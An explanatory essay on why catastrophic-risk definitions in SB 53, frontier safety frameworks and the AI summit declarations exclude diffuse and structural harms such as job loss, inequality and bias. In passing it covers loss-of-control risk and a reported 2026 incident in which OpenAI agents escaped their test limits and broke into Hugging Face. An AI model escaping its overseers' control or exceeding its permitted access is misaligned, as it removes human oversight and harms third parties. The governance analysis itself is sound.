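# Exclusion of diffuse and structural harms from catastrophic AI risk definitions

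## What a risk definition decides, and which harms are in dispute

Laws and company policies for the most capable AI models usually impose duties only for catastrophic risk, which each document defines for itself. Most definitions describe a sudden event with many deaths or very large losses, such as a chemical attack, a cyberattack on a power grid or an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Critics object that this leaves out harms that build slowly or fall in small amounts on many people, such as job loss, inequality, discrimination and damage to public knowledge. Defenders reply that the definitions are narrow on purpose.

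The most capable general AI models of their time are called frontier models. Laws need a more precise definition, usually based on the computing power used in training. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) sets the threshold at 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning.

Under the same statute, many of a developer's duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for assessing whether its models could pose a catastrophic risk, and for reducing that risk. It must summarize its assessments when it releases a new model, and regularly send the state summaries of the catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. If such a risk results in harm, the developer must report it within 15 days. A few incidents must be reported even if there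 is no catastrophe, such as a loss of control that injures one person. But a wave of layoffs or a biased hiring tool triggers none of these duties. The developer may study such harms voluntarily, and other laws may cover them.

Companies draw a similar boundary in their frontier safety frameworks, which are published policies on which severe risks a developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic and OpenAI published early versions in late 2023, and 16 companies pledged in May 2024 to write their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, later counted 12 developers that had published one. For example, if tests show that a model could help a novice build a chemical weapon, the developer adds safeguards before release or holds the model back. A risk that the framework omits has no threshold, so no test result for that risk can trigger these measures.

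### Five elements of a definition

The American definitions roughly describe a catastrophic risk as a risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damaged or lost property, in a single incident, through a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. This definition contains a severity threshold, a choice of which kinds of loss count, a single-incident rule, a list of qualifying causes and a required causal contribution.

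Any one of these can shut a harm out. Suppose that a frontier model, running as an autonomous agent, breaks into a pension fund and moves $2 billion abroad in one night. The theft meets every part of the definition. Now change one fact at a time:

- The agent takes only $900 million. The loss falls under the severity threshold.
- The agent takes no money and publishes the medical records of ten million pensioners. Nobody dies or suffers an injury, and no property goes missing, so this is the wrong kind of loss.
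- Copies of the agent, working for unrelated thieves, take $20 each from 100 million savers over two years. The total is still $2 billion, but no single incident contains it.
- The fund's managers ask the model for investment advice, follow it, and lose $2 billion in a day. Bad advice is not on the list of qualifying causes.
- Human thieves carry out the break-in and use the model only to correct the spelling in their emails. The model's causal contribution is too slight.

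The severity threshold gets a lot of attention, perhaps because it is a number. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison by the Washington think tank CSIS, put the thresholds in American bills at 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage, while the European Union's approach also covers rights violations and environmental harm.

The kind of loss a definition counts can matter more. The US Federal Emergency Management Agency's definition of a catastrophic incident goes beyond deaths and money to include extraordinary disruption to the economy, national morale and government functions. The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* quotes this definition as a precedent. Laws can also differ on what counts as property. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds that the EU's rules for AI systems would probably not require a report of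 an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, because the rules seem to count only physical objects as property and nothing physical broke. California's statute expressly includes intangible property.

Diffuse harms, which are made up of many small losses that don't occur in a single event, tend to fail to meet several elements of a definition at once. Job loss from automation, for example, kills nobody directly, and the lost wages are not obviously property. It also has no single incident and results from ordinary, lawful sales of a working product. To include job loss, a legislature would have to delete the single-incident rule, rewrite the list of causes, and probably change the kinds of loss covered.

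Company frameworks rarely state a single-incident rule explicitly, but many have a similar effect because they favor fast-acting harms. The Frontier Model Forum lists four features that make a risk suitable for a framework: the model adds danger beyond existing tools, the impact is severe and large, a credible pathway leads to it, and the impact could be instantaneous or irreversible. The Forum includes the last because such risks give little warning, so developers may have no time to react. Meta's framework has a close equivalent, "instantaneous or irremediable". Read literally, this would include a slow harm that nobody could undo, but the harm would still have to meet Meta's other criteria, one of which requires a threat scenario that the company can simulate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades these policies, gave Meta 10 percent for justifying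 its exclusions and found no stated reason for leaving out persuasion, among other risks.

### Slow, spread out, structural

"Slow", "diffuse" and "structural" describe a harm's timing, spread and traceability, though people who argue about these definitions often use the words interchangeably. Timing is how long a harm takes to arrive. Spread is how many people share it, and therefore how small each share may be. Traceability is whether anyone can point to an actor whose different conduct would have prevented it. A structural harm comes from the way AI changes markets, institutions or power rather than from such an actor.

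Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued for the structural category. Analysts at the time mostly sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in ways its makers did not intend. Both categories focus on the last step in the causal chain and suggest changing one agent's behavior, by restraining the malicious user or making the engineer more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe observed that in many situations the risk would stay about the same whatever any one agent did. They suggested that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving. Their historical example is the European railways before the First World War. Interlocking timetables pushed governments to mobilize quickly and completely, so on one contested reading the railways helped bring on the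 war while working as intended.

AI and the structures around it affect each other. If AI makes it more attractive to replace workers with capital, labor displacement follows without any malfunction or abuse. Existing structures can also cause what looks like a simple accident. When an Uber self-driving car killed someone in 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared that an oversensitive car would look worse than competitors' cars. The division therefore works better for sorting causes than events, since one crash can have causes of more than one type.

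The findings that open SB 53 cite catastrophic risks from "malicious uses and malfunctions", that is, misuse and accidents. A list of qualifying causes built from only those two excludes structural harms, however large.

Structural harms can be sudden and catastrophic, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's leading case, nuclear war. AI might let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state might fear losing its power to retaliate, and in a crisis one of them might strike first. This could happen without any AI system being misused or malfunctioning. Harm can also be slow without being structural. If a model gives a hospital chain slightly wrong dosing advice for five years, the harm is slow, but it is clear who is responsible.

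A harm can be structural and still be someone's fault, although Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher commenting on the post *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, took the word "structural" to suggest that no specific person or organization was in the wrong. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test depends on what would have changed the outcome. An employer who replaces staff with software acts on purpose, and people may well blame that employer, but its competitors might still replace their staff if it held back.

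The disputed harms differ on the three properties. A chemical attack, which all sides would call catastrophic, serves as a comparison.

| Harm | Timing | Spread | Traceable to one actor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical attack | Sudden | Concentrated | Yes |
| Job loss | Slow across an economy, sudden for one firm's staff | Spread over occupations, sometimes heavy in one town or age group | Each layoff has an employer; the total does not |
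| Inequality | Slow | Spread over a whole society | Rarely |
| Epistemic harm | Quick for one false story, slow for the loss of a shared picture of reality | Spread | A propaganda campaign has an author; general erosion does not |
| Discrimination | Often immediate | Falls on individuals and adds up over a group | Often |

Epistemic harm means damage to people's ability, singly or together, to form accurate beliefs and reason about them. The row for discrimination is the awkward one for anybody who describes the whole dispute as one about slow harms. A screening tool rejects an applicant on a particular morning, and both the employer and the vendor have names. A committee of the California Assembly warned that flawed automated decision systems can have devastating effects in employment, housing, health care and criminal justice, all of them places where a decision lands on an identifiable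 person. Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves put accidental algorithmic bias among the risks that single companies or countries can suitably tackle. Discrimination falls outside the catastrophic definitions anyway, because a lost job offer is neither a death nor a billion dollars of property, and because biased judgment is not a qualifying cause. (The pattern can still be hard to see. One rejected applicant learns little from one rejection, and the bias may show only in the statistics.)

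The risks that companies test for tend to be sudden and traceable. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) classified chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk as intentional, the work of a single agent, and linear, meaning that one step leads directly to the next. Chin treated these risks, along with cyber offense and sudden loss of control, as the basis of developers' usual capability tests, and added gradual loss of control separately, as a threat that more people now find credible. Chin classified mass unemployment as a first-order effect that could lead to political instability and societal breakdown.

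### How much wider the general catalogues are

Researchers who list AI risks in general, with no legal duty attached, do include diffuse and structural harms. The largest such catalogue is probably the MIT AI Risk Repository, presented in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). It sorts 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks into seven domains and 24 subdomains. One domain covers discrimination and toxic content, and another covers misinformation. A third, socioeconomic and environmental harm, includes the concentration of power, inequality, worse jobs and the devaluation of human effort. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* gives loss of consensus reality its own entry, which describes how highly personalized misinformation shows people only what matches their existing beliefs and so weakens social cohesion and politics.

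In the 2024 version of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues; updated in 2025), socioeconomic and environmental harms made up 19 percent of the listed risks and appeared in 76 percent of the documents. Discrimination and toxicity made up 15 percent of the risks and appeared in 70 percent of the documents. Weapons and cyberattacks (5 percent), AI that pursues its own goals (7 percent) and dangerous capabilities (4 percent) are the subdomains closest to the legal definitions, and together they made up about a sixth of the listed risks.

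These figures count mentions of risks, and Slattery and colleagues say they could not capture how likely or severe those risks are. A defender of narrow definitions can fairly argue that frequent mention is no reason to regulate something as a catastrophe.

In a later study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate the severity of the same 24 risks over three rounds, in which they could read one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization, such as the global collapse of democracy. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years. When they were asked to assume practical,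 cost-effective countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10 percent. Three were at 12 percent (dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm) and two were at 11 percent (inequality and unemployment, and power centralization).

So a panel given a different definition rated some structural harms almost as high as weapons. It is less clear how strong this evidence is. The numbers are averages of subjective guesses, and Saeri and colleagues warn that small changes to the scale could push individual risks across the 10 percent line. The financial threshold also favors broad harms, because $100 billion is small compared with the yearly output of a large economy, and anything that affects a whole labor market could reach it without being dramatic. The survey does not require the losses to come from a single incident, so they can add up over many.

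### The criticism and the two replies

The criticism is older than the current laws. In a 2024 letter about SB 1047, an earlier California bill, Representative Zoe Lofgren wrote that it seemed skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored demonstrable ones, including misinformation, discrimination and workforce displacement. Marcus quoted the letter in *Why California’s AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law* and agreed that the bill was too narrow, although he supported it. More recently, *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) objects that no governance framework sets a number at which total labor displacement becomes a violation, or requires anyone to monitor wages and inequality for that purpose. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, criticizes risk-based regulation in general, arguing that its categories carry judgments about whose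 interests matter most and leave out marginalized groups. Some writers go further and argue that small harms can build up to a catastrophe, an idea known as accumulative risk.

People disagree about which harms count as demonstrable. Lofgren counted workforce displacement as demonstrable, but *Astra* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks in India that deliberately focuses on harms seen in practice, leaves out economy-wide displacement as too speculative for now. It leaves out the long-term erosion of human cognition and catastrophic risks for the same reason.

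One reply to the criticism is that people who disagree about other harms can agree on this short list, and that this agreement makes rules possible. The Frontier Model Forum writes that governments across jurisdictions generally acknowledge the risks in company frameworks, whereas culture may shape how people perceive other AI risks. It adds that this agreement suits the methods of safety engineering, which need defined thresholds and tests of whether a safeguard works. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53 on related grounds, arguing that disclosure and incident reporting keep regulation close to demonstrated risks and leave room for experiment.

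One argument for leaving some harms out of the definition is that employment, discrimination, privacy or consumer law can deal with them better. Many such laws exist. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that 38 American states passed more than 100 AI-related laws in the year before SB 53, most of them on consumer protection and bias. But coverage is uneven. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* sorts more than 1,000 laws, standards and similar documents by the risks they address. Power centralization and the economic and cultural devaluation of human effort are among the least covered subdomains, and privacy is among the most covered. Most of the documents are American, and a language model sorted them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative calls the patterns indicative in *AI Governance* and is still validating them.

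## The AI safety summits and government safety institutes

Defenders of narrow definitions argue that people who disagree about other AI harms can still agree on a short list of dangers. Governments first tried to write such a list together in November 2023, when representatives of 28 countries and the European Union met at Bletchley Park for Britain's AI Safety Summit. They changed the list at later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and had stopped using the word "safety" by the New Delhi summit.

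### Four summits

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, covers two groups of harms but mentions catastrophic harm only in its passage on frontier models. The first group concerns AI already in use in housing, employment, health and justice. The governments affirmed that fairness, bias mitigation, privacy and human oversight need attention, noted that AI can generate deceptive content, and called it necessary and urgent to address these issues. The second group concerns frontier models, where they saw "particular safety risks" from intentional misuse and unintended problems of control. They were most concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and cases where frontier AI may amplify risks such as disinformation.

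The governments welcomed work on everyday harms in existing international forums, but for frontier risks they set their own agenda of building a shared evidence base, risk-based national policies, and tools for testing models. This agenda matched the purpose of the meeting, which the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes as finding next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. The governments named misuse and failures of control as the two causes of frontier risk, so harms that come from markets or institutions had no obvious place on the agenda. The declaration never names job loss or inequality as a risk. California's legislature later listed nearly the same two causes in the findings of SB 53.

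In a speech around the time of the summit, US Vice President Kamala Harris argued for a broader definition of "safety". She said any definition must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals, communities and institutions (Hypebeast, *Biden-Harris Administration Launches AI Safety Institute*, 2023).

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies pledged to write frontier safety frameworks. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others had joined by February 2025. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. In the extreme case, it would not develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not keep below those thresholds. The commitments don't list the severe risks; each company chooses its own, with input from its home government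 and others where appropriate. In a separate passage, the companies promise to prioritize research on societal risks. So a company could study its models' effects on jobs without setting a threshold for them and still meet its commitments.

Governments at Seoul were somewhat more specific. Twenty-seven nations agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, and the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* mentions building biological and chemical weapons as an example. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who led a scientific report for the summit, welcomed the company pledges in remarks that Tech Monitor published, but said regulation would have to accompany them.

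France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and proposed a much broader statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that covered the future of work, market concentration and the environment. About 60 countries signed, including China and India, but the United States and Britain did not. According to Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'*, the British government thought the text lacked "practical clarity". British officials also wanted more on national security.

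The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, in February 2026, attracted the most signatures of any of the summits, and its declaration contains the least about danger. India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) lists 90 countries, the European Union and a UN agricultural fund as endorsers, up from the 88 that Fortune (2026) counted when the declaration came out. The words "risk", "harm" and "safety" do not occur in it. It treats work as a matter of skills, with voluntary principles for retraining, and energy use as a matter of efficiency. AI companies made separate voluntary commitments at the summit. *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (Global Government Forum, 2026) reports that under one of these, companies would share insights from data on how people use their models, to provide evidence about jobs and skills. This might help governments see job loss,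 a diffuse harm, coming earlier, though nobody would have a duty to act on it.

By late 2026 some governments were again using the language of the Bletchley summit. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 group of large economies to agree on AI when Britain hosts it in 2027. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) lists control, transparency and independent verification among his principles. The next summit in the original series will take place in Geneva in June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives it two very broad priorities, prosperity for all and trustworthy use.

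The Seoul commitments are still voluntary, although California now requires the largest developers to publish a framework. In July 2026, several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits and broke into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, then asked the AI minister in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient.

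### From safety to security

Britain used the Bletchley summit to launch an AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests frontier models before and after release. Its initial remit was broad. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, officials promised that it would explore all the risks, from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely.

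On February 14, 2025, days after the Paris summit, the UK technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, says the institute will concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In the same release, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said security had been the focus from the start.

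Those assurances are hard to reconcile with the 2023 remit, which named bias. They may describe the staff's actual work more accurately, although Fortune (2025) pointed out that the institute had explicitly addressed societal issues such as the manipulation of public opinion. Some of that work continued after the institute was renamed. In late 2026 the AI Security Institute was still featuring its large experiments on how AI models persuade people, which had been published in *Science*. Epistemic harm thus remained part of the institute's research after bias was dropped from its remit.

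Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) explained the decision in a letter to Onwurah, saying that the department was dealing with bias elsewhere, through a grant competition called the Fairness Innovation Challenge and its work on AI assurance (methods for checking that AI systems are trustworthy). This resembles the other-laws argument, but Kyle pointed to programs instead of laws, and neither program obliges a developer to fix a biased model. In *AI Security Institute*, a statement to Parliament on the same day, Kyle (2025) hinted at another motive. Kyle told members that the institute's work did not center on "deciding what counts as bias and discrimination", an argument that a body of technical testers might well want to avoid.

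Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization that studies AI and society, objected at once. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he warned that the government risked abandoning work on a range of harms it had promised to tackle through the institute, and saw no clear plan to address them elsewhere. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* includes a longer version of his remarks, which also mentions AI's effects on inequality, jobs and the environment. Kyle's letter offers a replacement for the institute's work on bias but does not offer one for work on these other effects.

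The new remit probably reflects politics more than a rule about blame. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* describes the remit as limited to harms with "a clear perpetrator", which fits weapons and fraud. But Kyle's letter also includes possible danger from the models themselves, and a model that escapes control need not have a perpetrator. The rule also doesn't explain why bias is excluded, since discrimination is often traceable too. The Center observes that some people had come to associate "AI safety" with ideas such as emotional harm, which it calls a highly partisan issue. The American government also dropped the word "safety" in June 2025, when the Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

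The British institute's work in late 2026 follows the narrower remit. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on cyber defense, incidents involving autonomous agents and loss of control. In November, Burnham read in Parliament from a letter in which the institute warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them, though it remained "highly uncertain". The institute still depends on the cooperation of the companies it tests because, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, it has no legal power to make them share their models. This dependence may favor a narrow remit, because a company that welcomes free expert testing for weapons risks has less reason to invite government scientists to study its effect on wages.

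### A scientific report with a wider scope

The Bletchley governments also backed a scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and over 30 countries and international organizations nominated advisers. It sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. ("Systemic" here means society-wide, a looser sense than the one in the EU AI Act.)

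The chapter on systemic risks covers labor markets and human autonomy. Bengio and colleagues expect AI to automate many cognitive tasks and report that economists disagree about how far this will reduce employment. The early evidence they reviewed showed no effect on total employment but signs of weaker demand for younger workers in some occupations exposed to AI. On autonomy, they cite early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking.

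The first edition, from January 2025, was broader still. It had a section on bias and listed market concentration, environmental damage and loss of privacy among its systemic risks. For the second, Bengio and colleagues concentrated on risks that emerge at the frontier of AI capabilities, keeping job loss but dropping the separate section on bias.

A scientific report can cover more than a commitment because it obliges nobody to act. It can record that economists disagree about unemployment without settling the question. Companies that sign a commitment need to know which response each test result requires and who must respond. Before release, a developer can measure how much a model helps a novice plan a chemical attack, but no comparable test shows how many clerks will lose their jobs, because that depends on what employers, competitors and governments do afterwards. This is a good reason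 to treat job loss differently from weapons, but not to leave it out of frontier AI policy altogether.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) offers a way to address both catastrophic and structural harms. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the report for the World Internet Conference, an international organization based in Beijing, with contributors from Chinese companies and European research groups, among others. It divides frontier AI risks into five areas, including "Social Cognition and Structural Risks", which sits alongside catastrophic and existential risks. Its recommendations depend on how a harm develops. Where consequences may be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends testing before deployment, with capability thresholds set in advance. Where effects accumulate and there is more time to intervene, as in employment and education, it recommends sustained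 monitoring and early adjustment, though somebody would still need the authority to make the adjustment.

### The critics' case

Critics objected to the summits' priorities before the first one opened. In July 2023 the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office, published the editorial *AI safety on whose terms?* in *Science*. They argued that the prevailing technical agenda for AI safety was inadequate for answering the most important questions. Companies were reportedly investing heavily in that agenda while cutting the teams that handled harms from their existing products. Lazar and Nelson called for a sociotechnical approach, which studies a model together with the people and institutions around it. On this view, a model that passes every technical test could still be unsafe for the people subject to it.

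On October 30, 2023, more than 100 organizations and individuals called the Bletchley summit a missed opportunity in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak. The Trades Union Congress, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group coordinated the letter. The signatories objected that the summit was a closed-door event focused on remote existential risks from systems whose makers were helping to shape the rules, and that the communities and workers most affected by AI had been marginalized. They listed harms already happening, including dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling of loan applicants, and biometric surveillance.

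Later events have undermined the charge of remoteness. Besides the Hugging Face break-in, The Straits Times reports that Burnham saw evidence of AI assistance in a November 2026 cyberattack that forced services offline at Britain's work and pensions ministry. The ministry pays pensions and welfare benefits, so such attacks can affect the people the letter's signatories were worried about. Burnham also told members of Parliament that November had brought more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. None of this weakens the signatories' complaint about who was invited. The guest list included a few critics, such as the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but attending a two-day meeting is very different from having a say over its agenda.

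Domino and Weedon (2026) revived the criticism in September 2026 with *Who Is AI Risk For?*, after leaders of AI companies had published a new round of warnings. They argue that the supposedly objective risks on experts' lists reflect "human choices about what to name, measure, and address". Companies build their risk categories to meet operational needs, such as setting priorities and complying with regulation, and those categories influence which risks everybody else thinks about. Terms such as "mitigations" and "safeguards" also direct attention to technical fixes and away from the rights of the people harmed and the remedies open to them.

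Domino and Weedon's best example is the Hugging Face incident. News reports described a rogue or out-of-control AI. They write that the independent investigation excluded governance from its scope, yet detailed several human design decisions that had contributed to the break-in. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had identified an agent from the experiment accessing the internet in May. If Domino and Weedon are right, a narrow view of risk can distort the response even to an incident it covers.

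Still, the fact that people choose risk categories doesn't mean they have chosen badly. A list based on human rights would also be a human choice, and the people writing it would have to decide what to measure. Domino and Weedon do show that a list of catastrophic risks has to be justified, because no fact about the models determines which harms belong on it.

### Agreement without shared reasons

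One such defense is the consensus argument, and legal theory offers a careful version of it. In his 1995 article *Incompletely Theorized Agreements*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described how people with incompatible principles make decisions together by agreeing on a particular result and leaving the deeper reasons open. One person may want to protect an endangered species because God made it and another because it might yield a medicine, and both can vote for the same law. Sunstein saw this as a strength because people can act without first settling their deepest disagreements, and nobody has to lose an argument about fundamental values. People can also agree on an abstract principle but disagree about what it requires in particular cases.

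Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas applied the idea to AI in *Bridging the gap* (2021). Researchers concerned with near-term harms and those concerned with long-term risks had drifted into separate camps. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate on selected policy projects that would serve both, while each kept its own view of what matters most. Testing models for help with chemical weapons looks like a natural candidate, since both a person who fears human extinction and a police chief who fears one attack on a subway can support it.

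This is a reason to include chemical weapons on the list, but not to exclude discrimination. Stix and Maas wanted projects that both camps would value, and a definition that covers only one camp's concerns doesn't fit that proposal well. Agreement alone isn't a reason to prefer the short list either, because at Bletchley the same governments recognized both groups of harms and called action on bias and privacy urgent.

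Defenders of a narrow scope must therefore also argue that agreement on everyday harms would collapse once somebody tried to turn it into rules. Sunstein's second kind of agreement makes this plausible. Almost any government can sign a sentence in favor of reducing bias. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) describes how China's 2023 rules for generative AI require providers both to avoid discrimination and to uphold "core socialist values". Few of the other Bletchley signatories would accept that as a joint standard. But "severe risk" was abstract too. The companies at Seoul agreed to set thresholds without agreeing on what the thresholds should measure, and neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration contains the shared thresholds that governments had promised to work on.

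It also matters which countries took part. Those at Bletchley included China, India and Brazil, but only three from sub-Saharan Africa: Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda. The group at Seoul was smaller. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) names the leaders of ten countries and the European Union. All ten countries are rich, and none is in Africa or Latin America. At New Delhi, with 90 countries, the text dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and development, and no longer included the frontier risks. The larger membership can't fully explain the change, since India chose the themes as host and the American government had changed its policy since Bletchley. But it is hard to argue that the world's governments are converging on the short list when the text that most of them endorsed does not contain it.

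Governments outside the smaller meetings also had other priorities. At a UN dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke for about 40 countries in the Freedom Online Coalition. The threats he named were arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026).

China is a mixed case. According to Zhang and colleagues, its rules mainly target harms from content and security problems. A national standard from 2025 covers 31 categories of risk, including discrimination and commercial fairness, and an official but nonbinding framework has a whole category for societal risks. The same framework includes weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and the national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Zhang and colleagues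 want Chinese regulators to go further and require tests for catastrophic risks. So Chinese officials share the concern about catastrophe without treating it as a reason to leave other harms out. (A broad scope is not automatically the one that critics in London had in mind, since the Chinese rules single out services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people.)

The evidence supports a modest version of the consensus argument, that governments with very different politics accept weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as dangers worth working on together. It doesn't show that only these dangers can attract broad agreement, and neither does the Paris summit. Two important governments declined to sign the broad text there, but about 60 countries signed it. Britain's stated objections were that the text was vague and said too little about security, and it did not object to the passages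 on work.

### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Some critics add that focusing on existential risk, meaning human extinction or something comparably final, draws attention away from harms that are already happening. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this on the public in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with a total of 10,800 participants from the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, others read headlines about immediate problems such as bias, and others read about its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about each kind of risk.

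People who read the catastrophic headlines worried more about catastrophe and no less about immediate harms, which is evidence against the distraction claim as applied to ordinary readers. Respondents were also much more concerned about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the claim that worrying about extinction makes people worry less about harms such as unemployment, but many critics are concerned about competition for institutional resources. A legislature's time, a research budget and an institute's staff are limited, so more for one subject can mean less for another. The experiments measured none of these. They also can't show how a minister responds to years of lobbying, which is a much stronger influence than a few headlines in a survey.

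Evidence on institutions is harder to interpret. The British government put £100 million into the taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute, and in October 2023 it opened the Fairness Innovation Challenge with up to £400,000. The difference reflects the government's priorities, but it doesn't show that the smaller fund would have grown if ministers had worried less about frontier models. When bias left the institute's remit in 2025, Kyle's stated reasons were mostly about crime and national security.

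## California's SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it

The summit declarations were not binding, so they could leave "severe risk" vague, but a statute with penalties needs a definition that a company's lawyers can apply. California adopted one on September 29, 2025, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill. New York and Illinois have since adopted almost the same definition, and Anthropic's draft of a federal bill reuses it.

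### The definition, clause by clause

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in one long sentence, followed by a few exceptions. AGORA, an archive of AI laws, reproduces the enacted text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

The definition covers "a foreseeable and material risk", so a developer has to consider harms that have not happened yet. The legislature did not define "foreseeable" or "material". The risk must come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. The legislature presumably included storage because thieves could steal a model from a badly protected server and use it.

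The developer's activity must "materially contribute" to the harm. This causal test is fairly loose, since a developer can contribute materially to an attack that somebody else plans and carries out. New York's RAISE Act, as first drafted, required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that standard as narrower. Diffuse harms usually meet the "materially contribute" test. If a company buys a model and dismisses the staff whose work it now does, the model has plainly contributed to the job losses.

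The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property losses. Intangible property counts, but a separate section excludes "the loss of value of equity". If an AI product ruins a competitor and the competitor's shares lose $20 billion in value, that loss does not count towards the threshold.

The single-incident rule is in the words "arising from a single incident", which directly follow "property", leaving some doubt about whether they also apply to deaths. *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a September hearing, applies them to both. That reading is almost certainly right, because the list of dangerous conduct is attached to the same phrase. On the other reading, the list would restrict only property damage, and any 51 deaths to which a model materially contributed would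 qualify, whatever the model had done. The act does not define "incident".

The incident must involve a frontier model doing at least one of these things:

- "Providing expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Acting "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
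- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user."

SB 53's definition covers a model that helps with weapons, but it covers cyberattacks and the listed crimes only when the model acts on its own. A hack in which a gang consults a model at every step therefore seems to fall outside the definition, even if it destroys $5 billion of equipment. The July 2025 version of the bill, set out in the committee's earlier *SB 53* analysis (2025), had covered a model that could "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

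The definition has three exceptions. The first covers information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose model of the kind behind today's chatbots). A textbook would count as such a source, but a competitor's chatbot would not. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, which excludes lawful military operations regardless of how many people they kill. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute, which seems to repeat the causal test.

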